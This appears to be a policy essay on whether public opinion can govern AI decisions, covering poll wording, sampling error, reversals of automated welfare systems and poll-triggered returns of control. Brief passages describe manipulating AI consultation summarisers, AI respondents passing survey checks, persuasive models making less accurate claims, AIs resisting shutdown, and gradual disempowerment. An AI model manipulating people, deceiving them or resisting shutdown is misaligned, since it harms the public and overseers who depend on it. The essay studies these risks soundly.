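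The public would also find it hard to use the suggested yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Voters couldn't choose a sensible perplexity score, but they could say which abilities no company should build without permission, how much risk is acceptable, and who should judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Experts would then have to translate those answers into measurements.

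Such plans often leave out the public. Landemore points to a July 2026 statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" to act. The statement mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

### Expertise, speed and China

One reason officials discount public opinion is that they doubt its quality. A research project described on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, is based on the idea that politicians weigh public opinion according to how good they judge it to be. Doubts about public opinion on AI have some basis, but many politicians are no better informed than the public. In 2023 only 23 per cent of British members of parliament felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey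 finds* (2023) reports that only 6 per cent thought existing regulators had the skills to handle AI regulation.

Officials can make up for this by consulting experts. Aaronson and Moreno warn that many of these experts work for AI suppliers or have ties to them, and so stand to gain or lose from the rules. Independent experts would be better, at least on questions that don't depend on values.

Speed is a more practical objection. A Labour member told Carnegie UK that deliberation often means "slowing down decision-making", and an assembly can't help a tenant who needs this month's rent. But governments can be slow too. More than half of the popular changes that Toshkov and colleagues followed had not happened after four years. Colombia allowed nine days for comments on a roadmap that it had announced five months earlier, so it was partly responsible for the shortage of time.

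Competition with China comes up mainly in arguments about the most advanced models. According to the Washington Examiner, some in the industry warn that rules like those battleground voters favoured could slow American developers and put the country at a disadvantage. The worry is reasonable for a race to superintelligence, because a vote in one country can't restrain companies in another. It is almost irrelevant to AI decisions about housing benefit, because China gains nothing if a ministry spends another three months testing the AI's refusals. Where the worry is reasonable, the question put to voters could include the risk of falling behind.

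The most serious objection is that a hundred randomly chosen people have no mandate from the electorate, whereas a minister who overrules them can claim one from an election. This objection doesn't apply to a referendum, in which everyone may vote. The record is consistent with officials acting mostly on opinions that suit them. If they do, a binding referendum is the surest way to make them act on an unwelcome opinion.

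Binding votes leave nobody accountable for the result. If voters set a refusal threshold that leads to thousands of evictions, the minister can say that the voters chose it, and the voters can't be dismissed.

Level 2 of the Democracy Levels framework avoids this by leaving the minister responsible. At that level, an assembly's rule takes effect unless the minister formally amends or vetoes it. In France, the government could let a proposal die by weakening it or failing to schedule a vote. Under Level 2, it would have had to reject each proposal openly, and voters could have held that decision against it at the next election.

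AI companies would have no reason to accept such an arrangement for their models in general. But a ministry that buys a benefit system from one of them has more leverage, because it can write the default into the contract and refuse to pay for a system that doesn't follow the assembly's rule.

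## Whether polls and votes measure what the public wants

A rule that makes a ministry follow the public's wishes also makes it follow any mistake in measuring them. Suppose a pollster in the housing-benefit country asks whether AI should "help stop fraudulent claims", and most people say yes. If the pollster had asked whether AI should refuse claims that no official has read, most people might have said no. The ministry could build either system and cite a majority for it.

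In the autumn of 2026 American pollsters asked about AI so often that it is possible to see how much their questions mattered.

### The polls of autumn 2026

The Associated Press, a news agency, and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of them thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported from its own poll that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

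Alex Bores, a New York politician whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed, launched an organisation that September. It commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that voters of both parties thought the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. In October, Inquire, a Republican polling firm, surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that the firm did not disclose in its memo who had paid for the polling.

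The table paraphrases the questions.

| Who ran or commissioned the poll | What it asked | Result | What a minister could justify with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP and NORC | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast | Anything that slows AI companies down |
| AP and NORC | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important | An official's signature on each decision, or a ban on some systems |
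| CBS News | Should development slow down or stop? | Slow down, not stop | Stricter rules without a moratorium |
| Bores's organisation | Who should decide the future of AI? | The public, not billionaires | A referendum, an assembly or an ordinary law |
| Inquire (payer not disclosed) | Safety measures even if America is not always first, or innovation first with fewer rules? | 67% chose safety in both states | Government safety tests before release |

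None of these questions was about AI making decisions on benefits, loans or parole. The closest was the one about human control, which might mean stopping a model that has escaped its makers or having an official read every refusal. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver who explained people's concern by describing the film *The Terminator*. An answer given with that film in mind does not show what the respondent thinks about AI deciding housing benefit claims.

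Poll results on pausing AI development seem to conflict. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a pause eight days before CBS News reported that Americans did not want to stop. Some people may see a pause as a way to slow down. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. These shares add up to almost 140 per cent, so at least a third of adults must have supported both. A government can't do both at once, and the survey doesn't show which one those people would choose.

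The same survey conflicts with Bores's poll on who should be in charge. Its respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations highest among those who should determine how AI develops. Sceptics of referenda could cite the survey, and supporters the poll. If Bores's poll made voters choose between the public and billionaires, they could not choose scientists.

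Organisations that pay for polls can also decide which results to release. During Bores's unsuccessful campaign for Congress, a group that favours AI safeguards and takes money from Anthropic shared a poll that put him one point ahead. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that the opposing side, whose funders included OpenAI's president, also claimed the lead. A one-point lead is well within sampling error, so both claims could have come from real polls. Bores openly acknowledged the value of choosing the topic when he told Fortune that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs" (Gioino, 2026, *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*).

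### What the alternatives sound like

Support for caution depends partly on what pollsters offer as the alternative. In 2025 the Axios Harris poll asked people to choose between getting AI right, even if progress was slower, and rushing ahead at the risk of mistakes. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77 per cent chose to get it right. This is unsurprising, because the other option mentioned mistakes, which few people favour. Inquire's alternative to "reasonable" safety measures was more attractive, and about a quarter of voters chose it.

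Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey that gave a good reason for each option. 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The samples and dates differ, so wording may not explain the whole fall from 77 to 59 per cent. But a majority chose caution every time, even when the alternative sounded reasonable.

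A question can also suggest a danger that people hadn't considered. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the advocacy group Demand Progress asked whether people could soon use AI in dangerous ways, and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. 63 per cent said yes and 20 per cent were unsure. Some of those who said yes may never have thought about AI and weapons before.

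Poll results about AI depend heavily on the topic of the question. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2026), 63 per cent of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13 per cent thought it helped, a gap of 50 points. When the question was about their own lives, the gap was 4 points. A ministry that wanted to look responsive could ask about whichever topic produced results that supported its plans.

### Sampling error

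If pollsters draw *n* people at random from a large population, and a share *p* of them say yes, the true share will lie within

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

of the result in about 95 polls out of 100. For 504 people and an even split, this comes to 4.4 percentage points, which is the margin Inquire gives for Ohio. For AP-NORC's 2,140 adults the formula gives 2.1 points, but AP-NORC reports 2.9. The reason is probably weighting. Pollsters count some answers more heavily to make up for groups that respond less often, which makes the result less precise. Inquire's margin matches the formula for an unweighted sample, so the real uncertainty in Iowa and Ohio may be larger than it looks.

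Results for smaller groups are much less certain. Republicans in Iowa preferred safety measures to fewer rules by 50 to 39 per cent. If about 200 of the 501 Iowans polled were Republicans, the margin of error on that 11-point lead is about 13 points, so Republicans there may be evenly divided.

Polls taken months apart show how unreliable results by party and age can be. In early summer, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's September figures were 76 and 54 per cent, a gap of 22 points rather than 5. YouGov also found that adults under 45 were more likely than older people to be content with the pace, whereas AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried than those over 60. Republicans may have changed their minds because President Trump opposed slowing AI down, or the two pollsters may have reached different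 kinds of Republican.

The formula does not cover that second possibility, because it assumes a random draw. AP-NORC uses a probability panel, whose members researchers select at random and invite. Many cheaper polls rely on people who have signed up to answer surveys. Narrative Strategies (2026) used such a sample and states that the usual margin of error "does not strictly apply" to it. CBS News/YouGov (2026) weighted their May poll on AI by gender, age, race and education. As with Meta's forum, weights like these would not correct for volunteers' unusual interest in technology, which matters more for a question about AI than for one about roads.

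### Answers without opinions

People will give pollsters an opinion on something they have never heard of. In an American experiment around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third took a side when the interviewer did not offer "don't know" as an option.

Offering a "not sure" answer may also affect responses to the question about AI's pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) includes that answer, and 16 per cent chose it in February. In AP-NORC's poll, almost everyone took a position.

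| How fast is AI developing? | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slowly | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | Hardly any |

The "too fast" majority is the same size in both polls. The people who were unsure in one poll seem to correspond to those who called the pace about right or too slow in the other. If so, people who worry about AI's speed have a fairly settled opinion, while those who are content with it are often guessing. The polls were taken seven months apart with different panels, so the comparison isn't a proper experiment, but it is evidence that the majority isn't just noise.

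Other opinions have moved in one direction. According to Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54 per cent in April 2025 to 64 per cent in March 2026, while the share with no answer fell from 15 to 9 per cent. Rutgers found that 30 per cent of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19 per cent in late 2024. Gallup (2026) reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent within a year, after two years of gradual improvement. A ministry that acted on a 2024 survey would be relying on opinions many people no longer hold.

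Poll totals can also stay the same while many people change their minds. If 10 per cent of the population switches from yes to no and another 10 per cent from no to yes, the result is the same even though a fifth of the population has switched. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put the same core questions about AI to some 1,300 adults early in 2026 and again in the summer. Repeating questions this way tracks the totals, but to count the people who switched, researchers would have to compare two answers from the same person.

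How much this matters depends on how much people care about AI. AI came last among the 13 issues in the poll for Bores's organisation. Yet more than seven in ten voters in Iowa and Ohio told Inquire they would be more likely to support a Senate candidate who backed AI safety measures. They gave up nothing by saying so, though, and may still vote for that candidate's opponent because of taxes or abortion.

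### Three options and no winner

Even if every answer is sincere and settled, adding them up may not produce a single will of the people. Suppose the housing-benefit country has three options for refusals. Under A the AI decides alone, under B it advises an official, and under C humans decide without it. Voters rank them as follows.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
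|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | A: AI alone | B: AI advises | C: humans alone |
| 33% | B: AI advises | C: humans alone | A: AI alone |
| 32% | C: humans alone | A: AI alone | B: AI advises |

In a vote between A and B, the voters in the top and bottom rows prefer A, which wins by 67 to 33. B beats C by 68 to 32, but C beats A by 65 to 35. Every option loses to another by about two to one, a pattern that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

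Whoever writes the ballot paper can therefore choose the winner. A minister who wants full automation (A) would put it against B, and one who wants to get rid of the system (C) would put C against A. Holding two votes in a row would not help, because the option left out of the first vote always wins the second. If C enters last, for example, A beats B and then loses to C. If people vote only for their first choice, A wins with 35 per cent, although 65 per cent would rather have humans decide alone than automate fully.

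The cycle depends on the 32 per cent who rank the compromise last. They might reasonably think that an official who signs whatever the AI recommends is worse than an AI acting alone, because nobody can tell who is to blame. But if everyone saw the options as points on a line from most AI to least, nobody would put the middle one last and a cycle could not occur. Researchers who have looked for cycles in real elections have found few. A deliberative poll may make them even rarer by helping people see the options in the same way.

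Leaving an option off the ballot causes trouble even without a cycle. Suppose the last group instead ranks C first, B second and A third. B now beats A by 65 to 35 and C by 68 to 32, so it is the obvious choice. A referendum that offered only "AI" or "no AI" would still give C a 65 per cent majority, and the country would abandon a system that most voters wanted to keep as an adviser.

### When machines answer the questions

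A ministry could avoid the expense of a survey by having a language model answer as a thousand imaginary citizens would. Researchers give the model each citizen's age, sex, location and political leaning, and ask what such a person would say. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers with those from a long-running American election survey. The averages were close, but the simulated people differed too little from one another, and the same instructions produced different results a few months later. A simulation with too little variation might miss the tenants for whom a refusal would be a disaster.

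The Economist found that some models express more secular values than any society in the World Values Survey, which is another reason for caution about simulated polls. Such a model might still imitate a devout pensioner well, but its answers would need to be checked against those of real devout pensioners. Simulations also depend on old data. A model whose training ended in 2024 could hardly have predicted how many Americans would be angry about AI two years later.

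Simulation is safer when it fills gaps in a real survey, as in the Brazilian experiment where a model improved estimates from a small sample. Some consultations already do this. Lazar and Manuali describe one in which each participant judged only some of the statements and software estimated their reactions to the rest. A consultation on a thousand statements would be unworkable without such estimates, but the published results should separate people's answers from the software's estimates.

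Language models could also read the thousands of comments that a government consultation attracts. Lazar and Manuali note that ministers had promoted this idea more than researchers had, and that few results were available by mid-2024. A model only has to do better than officials, who already lose information and introduce bias when they summarise comments by hand.

People can manipulate a model in ways that would not work on an official. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 British experiment in deliberation to simulate participants who write for the model instead of for other people. Such contributions can make some views look more popular, suppress others or change the statement meant to express the group's consensus. The attacks' success depends on how opinion is divided and on the style of argument. Gudiño-Rosero also investigates a defence that screens contributions, records each person's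 opinion in a structured form and trains the model to resist. Until such defences are reliable, the public has to take the AI's summary on trust if the organiser publishes nothing else.

### Fake people and persuaded people

In 2017 the American communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake. This was before anyone could use a language model to vary each comment. Surveys are now vulnerable too. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes an AI respondent, built by the political scientist Sean Westwood, that passed 99.8 per cent of the standard checks for inattentive or automated answers.

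A few fake responses can reverse the result of a close poll. If 490 real people say yes to automated refusals and 510 say no, 21 fake yeses are enough. In a referendum with 20 million voters and the same split, a cheat would need about 400,000 extra votes, each under a name on the electoral roll. This is an underrated argument for referenda. Probability panels give polls some protection because people can join only by invitation, although a member could still let a chatbot fill in the form.

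Limiting a vote to people on the electoral roll doesn't stop AI from persuading them. In AP-NORC's September poll, 21 per cent of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10 per cent to decide who to vote for. If a chatbot changed the minds of one in twenty of those 10 per cent, all in the same direction, half a per cent of the electorate would switch sides and the gap between two options would shift by one percentage point. That would decide only a very close vote, but the share of people who consult AI may grow.

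Experiments suggest a real danger that AI could sway voters. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), found that conversations with AI considerably changed Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The effects may be smaller in a real campaign, because voters can ignore a chatbot, while people in an experiment have agreed to talk to it.

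If an AI adviser misled voters before a referendum, the result would correctly record what they wanted that day, but they might have wanted something else if they had heard accurate claims. Newspapers and politicians have always misled voters, but not through a single private adviser that could give millions of people the same false argument in different words.

### Which public to ask

An American poll can't settle the rules for a chatbot that people use worldwide. India and China would together have more than a third of the votes if every person counted equally, but each would have only as much say as an island of ten thousand people if every country did. Reporting results country by country avoids choosing between these methods only as long as the chatbot's maker can write different rules for different places. That wouldn't work for a decision to build superintelligence, which would affect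 everyone, including people who don't use AI.

Housing benefit has the opposite problem, because the system mainly affects a minority. Suppose 8 per cent of adults claim the benefit. A poll of 1,000 people would include about 80 claimants, too few to estimate their opinion to within ten points. If support for a refusal rule fell from 80 to 20 per cent among claimants and stayed the same among everyone else, national support would drop by less than five points, and a minister could report that the public was still satisfied.

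Pollsters can interview extra claimants and publish their answers separately. This measures claimants' opinion but doesn't establish how much weight it should have. Wrongful refusals harm claimants and wrongful payments cost taxpayers money, so both groups have some right to a say in the rule. A vote also can't decide who should vote, because somebody has to draw up the list of voters first. The people wrongly refused are the hardest to reach, because a register of current claimants would leave them out.

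### Making the measurement better

The cheapest way to improve a poll is to publish its exact questions. The Pew Research Center (2025) publishes its questionnaires, including the instruction to reverse the order of the answers for some respondents, so readers can see how it tries to prevent a bias towards the first answer listed. A pollster could also put two versions of a question to random halves of the sample. If a majority supports automated refusals both when the question mentions fraud and when it mentions evictions, the ministry has good reason to believe the result. If only one version gets a majority, publishing both shows readers that support depends on the wording, but not which wording is fair.

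Probability sampling prevents people from volunteering for a poll, but some of those invited may not reply, and some who do may have no opinion on the question. It also costs more than opt-in polling, which is a problem for anyone who wants to consult the public every week.

Letting voters rank several options would have kept the advisory system from losing in the example where they had to choose between "AI" and "no AI". Rankings also reveal any cycle in majority preferences, but somebody then has to adopt a rule for breaking it, preferably before anyone knows which option the rule would favour. Long lists make voting harder, and an option that isn't on the list still can't win.

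Independent auditors could check that respondents are real, that simulated answers are labelled and that an AI summary matches a random sample of the original comments. They would need access to the raw data, which conflicts with the privacy of tenants who criticise the government that pays their rent. An auditor could also approve every step of a poll about "stopping fraud" without noticing that the ministry meant to use it to justify automated refusals. The ministry and the tenants' associations could each write a version of the question, and the auditor could refuse to certify the poll unless the ministry published the results for both.

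## Whether the public can decide when humans take back control

Suppose the ministry asks a fair question, publishes the wording, and finds that most people want officials to decide housing-benefit claims again. The poll won't bring the officials back unless three conditions hold. The public must notice a problem while there is still time to act on it. Their verdict must be legally binding, or at least carry enough political weight that the minister can't ignore it. And some people must still know how to do the work.

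### Why delegation can be hard to undo

In principal-agent theory, a principal hands a task to an agent, who usually knows more about it. A homeowner can see that the roof still leaks but not whether the builder was careless or unlucky. Economists therefore study how principals can monitor agents, reward good results and dismiss agents who do badly.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply principal-agent theory to public services. An AI system has no motive to shirk, so bonuses and threats don't work on it, but biased training data or a badly chosen goal can still produce results the government didn't want. The theory also assumes that the principal can dictate the terms of the contract, which a ministry can't do if it depends on one supplier's software and has let its own experts go. Greater skill also makes the agent harder to check,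 as it does with the expert agencies that Congress creates.

Wuttke and colleagues identify three risks, which correspond roughly to the three conditions. If nobody can assess how the AI decides, people may not notice its faults. If they can't contest its decisions, noticing a fault achieves little. And a government that has become dependent on the AI may have no staff left who could replace it.

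To see how people react to these risks, the researchers showed 1,198 people in the UK three short descriptions each, one of tax administration, one of welfare benefits and one of bail. They randomly varied whether the work in each description was done by humans, by an AI system with clear benefits, or by an AI system with the same benefits and one of the three risks. In the welfare description with the dependency risk, an AI had cut the wait for a decision from weeks to days, and the government had then laid off many officials. When the AI began making mistakes about self-employed applicants, nobody left could find the cause, and experts warned that going back to human assessment would be nearly impossible.

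The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people read | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but the state depends on it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but people can hardly contest it | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but nobody can see how it decides | 2.66 | 5.43 |

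People who read only about the benefits trusted the government more, although they felt a little less in control. Reading about any one of the risks lowered trust below its level without AI. Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of the people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". A system saves time and money, people approve, the government relies on it more, and the drawbacks become visible only later. This makes it hard for the public to take decisions back, because approval is highest in the early years, when the old staff are still employed and reversal would be easy. A majority for reversal may form only after those staff have left.

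The experiment doesn't prove that opinion would follow this course, because participants were told about the dependency instead of discovering it themselves. But in a pre-test with 301 other people, even the description that mentioned only benefits made people more likely to agree that the government could no longer function effectively without AI, so some people evidently work out the risk for themselves. The description of human officials was also unflattering, with waits of four to six weeks for a welfare decision, so part of the rise in trust may be a response to faster service rather than to AI itself.

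In the welfare answers, which matter most for housing benefit, dependency raised the feeling of lost control by 1.20 points compared with the human version. It lowered trust in government by only 0.24 points, which could be due to chance. A ministry that asked people whether they trusted the government might conclude that little was wrong, so it would learn more by asking whether they felt in control.

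### Three systems that humans took back

Governments have reversed automated decisions before, though the systems involved were much simpler than today's AI.

| | England's exam grades | Australia's Robodebt | The Dutch SyRI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it did | Adjusted the grades that schools proposed when the pandemic cancelled exams | Raised welfare debts by averaging people's income | Combined government records to flag possible benefit and tax fraud |
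| How long it ran | Four days after the first results, in August 2020 | About four and a half years, from April 2015 to November 2019 | From 2014, when Dutch law authorised it, to 2020 |
| What ended it | Protest, with legal action looming | A court case that the government conceded | A court ruling |
| Who took over | Teachers, whose grades were already on file | Officials, who needed other evidence of a debt | Investigators, without the system's list of suspects |

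The English algorithm was meant to keep national results broadly in line with earlier years. Students received their A-level grades, which decide university places, on 13 August 2020. On 17 August the government and the exam regulator, Ofqual, dropped the algorithm and said students would get their school's grade, or the algorithm's if it was higher (UK Government, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*). Prospect's *What the A-level debacle teaches us about algorithms and government* (2020) attributes the reversal to public pressure and the threat of legal action. Ofqual's chair apologised to students and admitted that the approach had "damaged public confidence" and that appeals would have burdened teachers preparing for the new term (Taylor, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, 2020).

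All three conditions held unusually well in England. Students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. Ministers couldn't wait for the anger to pass, because universities were filling places and younger pupils' results were due on 20 August. Teachers had already submitted grades as an input to the algorithm, so a complete set of human decisions existed. Revised A-level grades reached schools on 19 August, according to the UK Government.

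Robodebt's failure was much less visible. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits, so the scheme demanded money back. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) explains that earlier versions of this check involved human oversight, but Robodebt relied on data matching alone. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people.

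Each of them received a separate letter, and many could have assumed that the mistake was their own. But according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunals struck down the use of income averaging in numerous cases and oversight agencies held several inquiries, while the scheme continued. Australians also returned the governing coalition in the federal elections of 2016 and 2019, but an election decides too many other things to show whether voters approve of a debt-collection formula.

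Averaging tax data ceased to be the sole basis for debts after Deanna Amato, who had received one of them, took the government to court. The government accepted that averaged data alone could not establish the debt, and consented to orders in Amato's favour, according to BTW Media. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the end of averaging as the sole basis for debts to November 2019. Four years later the government was still promising to add human staff at Centrelink, the welfare agency, as reported in InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023).

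In the Dutch case, activists sued the state in the District Court of The Hague, which ruled in 2020 that SyRI violated the right to privacy, according to Rights for Children's *Public sector 'AI' fail*. People often confuse SyRI with the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, which helped bring down the government in 2021 after the authorities falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. SyRI only suggested whom to investigate, so investigators still had their ordinary methods after it was stopped. A system that had been making the decisions itself would be harder to replace.

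None of the three reversals came from a referendum, and the same seems to be true more widely. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with somebody abandoning the system in at least one place. In most of those 24 cases the organisation that built or used the algorithm chose to stop. Courts, regulators and legislatures ended others. (The researchers picked cases with plenty of public documents, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate.)

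Press coverage was sometimes the fastest way to get an algorithm abandoned. Oregon officials ended a four-year project to predict child maltreatment two weeks after the Associated Press reported on it. Cases that went through courts or regulators took years, and lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours on one of them. Johnson and colleagues also found that algorithms in consumer products were abandoned sooner than those that governments used on people who might not know about them. Pittsburgh police tested a predictive system for more than a year before the public heard of it.

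In most cases where an algorithm was stopped, nobody reconsidered its earlier decisions. England's reissued grades were an exception. A law on returning control would therefore need to say what happens to tenants the system has already refused. It would also need to cover replacement systems. After the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction software PredPol, its maker changed the company's name and kept selling to other cities.

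### A trigger, a recall or an expiry date

A country could decide in advance how the public would take decisions back from AI. One way is a poll trigger, where a particular poll result would start the return of control. Another is a recall referendum on the AI system rather than a politician, where enough signatures would force a binding vote. The law could also give the AI its powers for a fixed period, after which they would lapse unless voters renewed them.

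| | Poll trigger | Recall referendum | Renewal vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Pollsters, every month | Campaigners, then voters | The government, which must hold and win a vote |
| If nobody does anything | The AI keeps its powers | The AI keeps its powers | Humans take over |
| Likely delay | One or a few months | Many months | Up to the full period between votes |
| Main weakness | Sampling error and bias | Affected people may be too few to force a vote | Voters may have no workable alternative |

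A recall referendum has the strongest claim to legal force, for the reasons that supporters of binding votes give. But holding one depends on a campaign to collect signatures. If 8 per cent of voters claim housing benefit and the law requires signatures from 10 per cent, claimants couldn't force a vote even if all of them signed, because they would also need signatures from people the system has never refused anything.

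A renewal vote shifts the burden of winning a majority from the people the system harms to the government that wants to keep it. But renewal votes are slow. If they are held every four years and a serious fault is equally likely to appear at any time, the average wait for the next vote is two years.

A renewal vote can also coerce voters, because even people who dislike the system will vote Yes if a No would mean that nobody could process next month's rent payments. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes certificates that could help. Regulators would issue one for each use of an AI system, with an expiry date, and could suspend it after a serious incident. They would score the system on five measures, including auditability and how reliably humans can override it or shut it down. For high-risk uses, every score would have to reach its threshold.

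Saparning gives voters no role in deciding when humans take back control. A renewal law could give them one by requiring the government to pass a test of its plan for a No vote before it could ask for a Yes. For example, officials might have to run one district without the AI for a month.

### What a poll trigger would do

The poll trigger looks like the quickest of the three, but sampling error could set it off by accident, just as it could end a ban on superintelligence that depended on monthly polls. Suppose pollsters ask 1,000 people every month whether officials should take over housing-benefit decisions, and the takeover begins as soon as more than half say yes. If only 48 per cent of the public want this, each poll still has a 10.3 per cent chance of showing a majority. Over twelve polls, the chance of at least one majority is about 73 per cent, so officials would probably take over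 within a year even though most people didn't want them to. If the law required two majorities in a row, the yearly risk would fall to about 10 per cent.

The stricter rule has a cost when the public really does want the change. If the true share is 52 per cent, each poll has an 89.7 per cent chance of showing a majority. Counting the first poll as month one, the average wait is then

- 1 / 0.897 ≈ 1.1 months if one majority is enough
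- (1 + 0.897) / 0.897² ≈ 2.4 months if it takes two in a row.

If the system wrongly refuses 1,000 tenants a month, waiting for the second majority would add about 1,200 wrongful refusals on average. A ministry should weigh these against the disruption of taking back control while most people oppose it.

A larger poll eases this trade-off. If one majority in a poll of 4,000 people is enough, the yearly risk is about 7 per cent when the true share is 48 per cent, and the average wait is barely more than one month when it is 52 per cent. Both figures are lower than when two polls of 1,000 in a row must show a majority, but each month's interviews would cost about four times as much.

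These figures assume that each poll is a simple random sample, that the polls are independent, and that opinion doesn't change during the year. An error shared by all the polls would do the most damage. If the people who answer surveys dislike AI slightly more than everybody else does, every poll might overstate support for humans taking back control by two points. True support of 48 per cent would then look like 50, and each poll would have an even chance of showing a majority. Even if the rule required two majorities in a row, the yearly risk would jump from about 10 to about 91 per cent. Repeating the poll or enlarging the sample would not help, because the same bias would remain. Using several polling firms with different panels might at least reveal it.

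The same rule might also give the work back to the AI whenever support for officials dropped below half. If opinion stayed close to half, officials and the AI could then replace each other several times a year, and tenants would not know who was reading their claims. It would be safer to use a poll result only to require the ministry to publish its error figures and parliament to hold a vote within a month.

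A national poll barely reflects what happens to claimants, so the law could also set a limit on wrongful refusals. Voters or an assembly would choose the limit, and auditors would raise the alarm when the system exceeded it.

### If the system acts faster than voters can

At 1,000 wrongful refusals a month, a referendum that took six months to organise would come after 6,000 of them. Some of those tenants would already have lost their homes, and the vote could not undo their evictions. To avoid this delay, officials could suspend the system at once, and the public could vote later on whether it should resume.

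A needless suspension also does harm. If officials need five weeks for a claim that the AI settles in a day, people with valid claims are left waiting for their rent money. The ministry could limit the damage by paying new applicants provisionally until somebody has read their claims, though some of those payments would be wrongful. The law should also set a date for the vote. Otherwise ministers could suspend the system indefinitely if they dislike it, or restart it as soon as the newspapers lost interest if they like it.

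A more serious difficulty is that the officials who can suspend an AI system are often the people who introduced it. In Australia, officials ignored serious questions about whether the Robodebt scheme was lawful. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes giving the power to a separate body. The idea comes from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, who wanted a separate branch of government to supervise officials. Taiwan's Control Yuan is such a branch and can censure officials and carry out audits. A similar body for AI could stop a system, restrict where officials use it, or order changes to it.

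Sun didn't want to leave this power with the legislature, because he expected a hostile majority to overuse it and a friendly one never to use it. He proposed electing the supervisors instead. Where that would require a new constitution, Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests an agency whose board members are appointed by the legislature and can be dismissed only for good cause. Even this may be hard in the United States, where Supreme Court rulings have limited agencies' independence from the president.

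An independent body would need the power to stop a system. Robodebt survived several inquiries by oversight bodies, so another body that could only write reports would probably have made little difference. It would also need information that governments seldom publish. Helsinki and Amsterdam keep public registers of their AI systems, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons found that for many systems the registers lack even basic figures on accuracy or fairness.

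A control body returns control to humans faster but not more democratically, since a few appointed people would decide for everyone. The later vote partly corrects that. Voters would also have better evidence than a campaign alone could give them, because by then they could compare several months of decisions by officials with the AI's record.

A public vote to suspend an AI is no use if the AI can resist being shut down or has already caused irreversible harm. The public has to decide about such systems before anybody builds them.

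### If there is never a moment to choose

All of these designs assume that people can point to something the AI has taken over. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control of society without a takeover that anyone could point to. They say governments serve people partly because people vote, but also because governments need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A state that could get its revenue, administration and security from AI would have less reason to listen to its citizens. They compare such a state to those that live on oil money and so depend less on taxpayers' goodwill.

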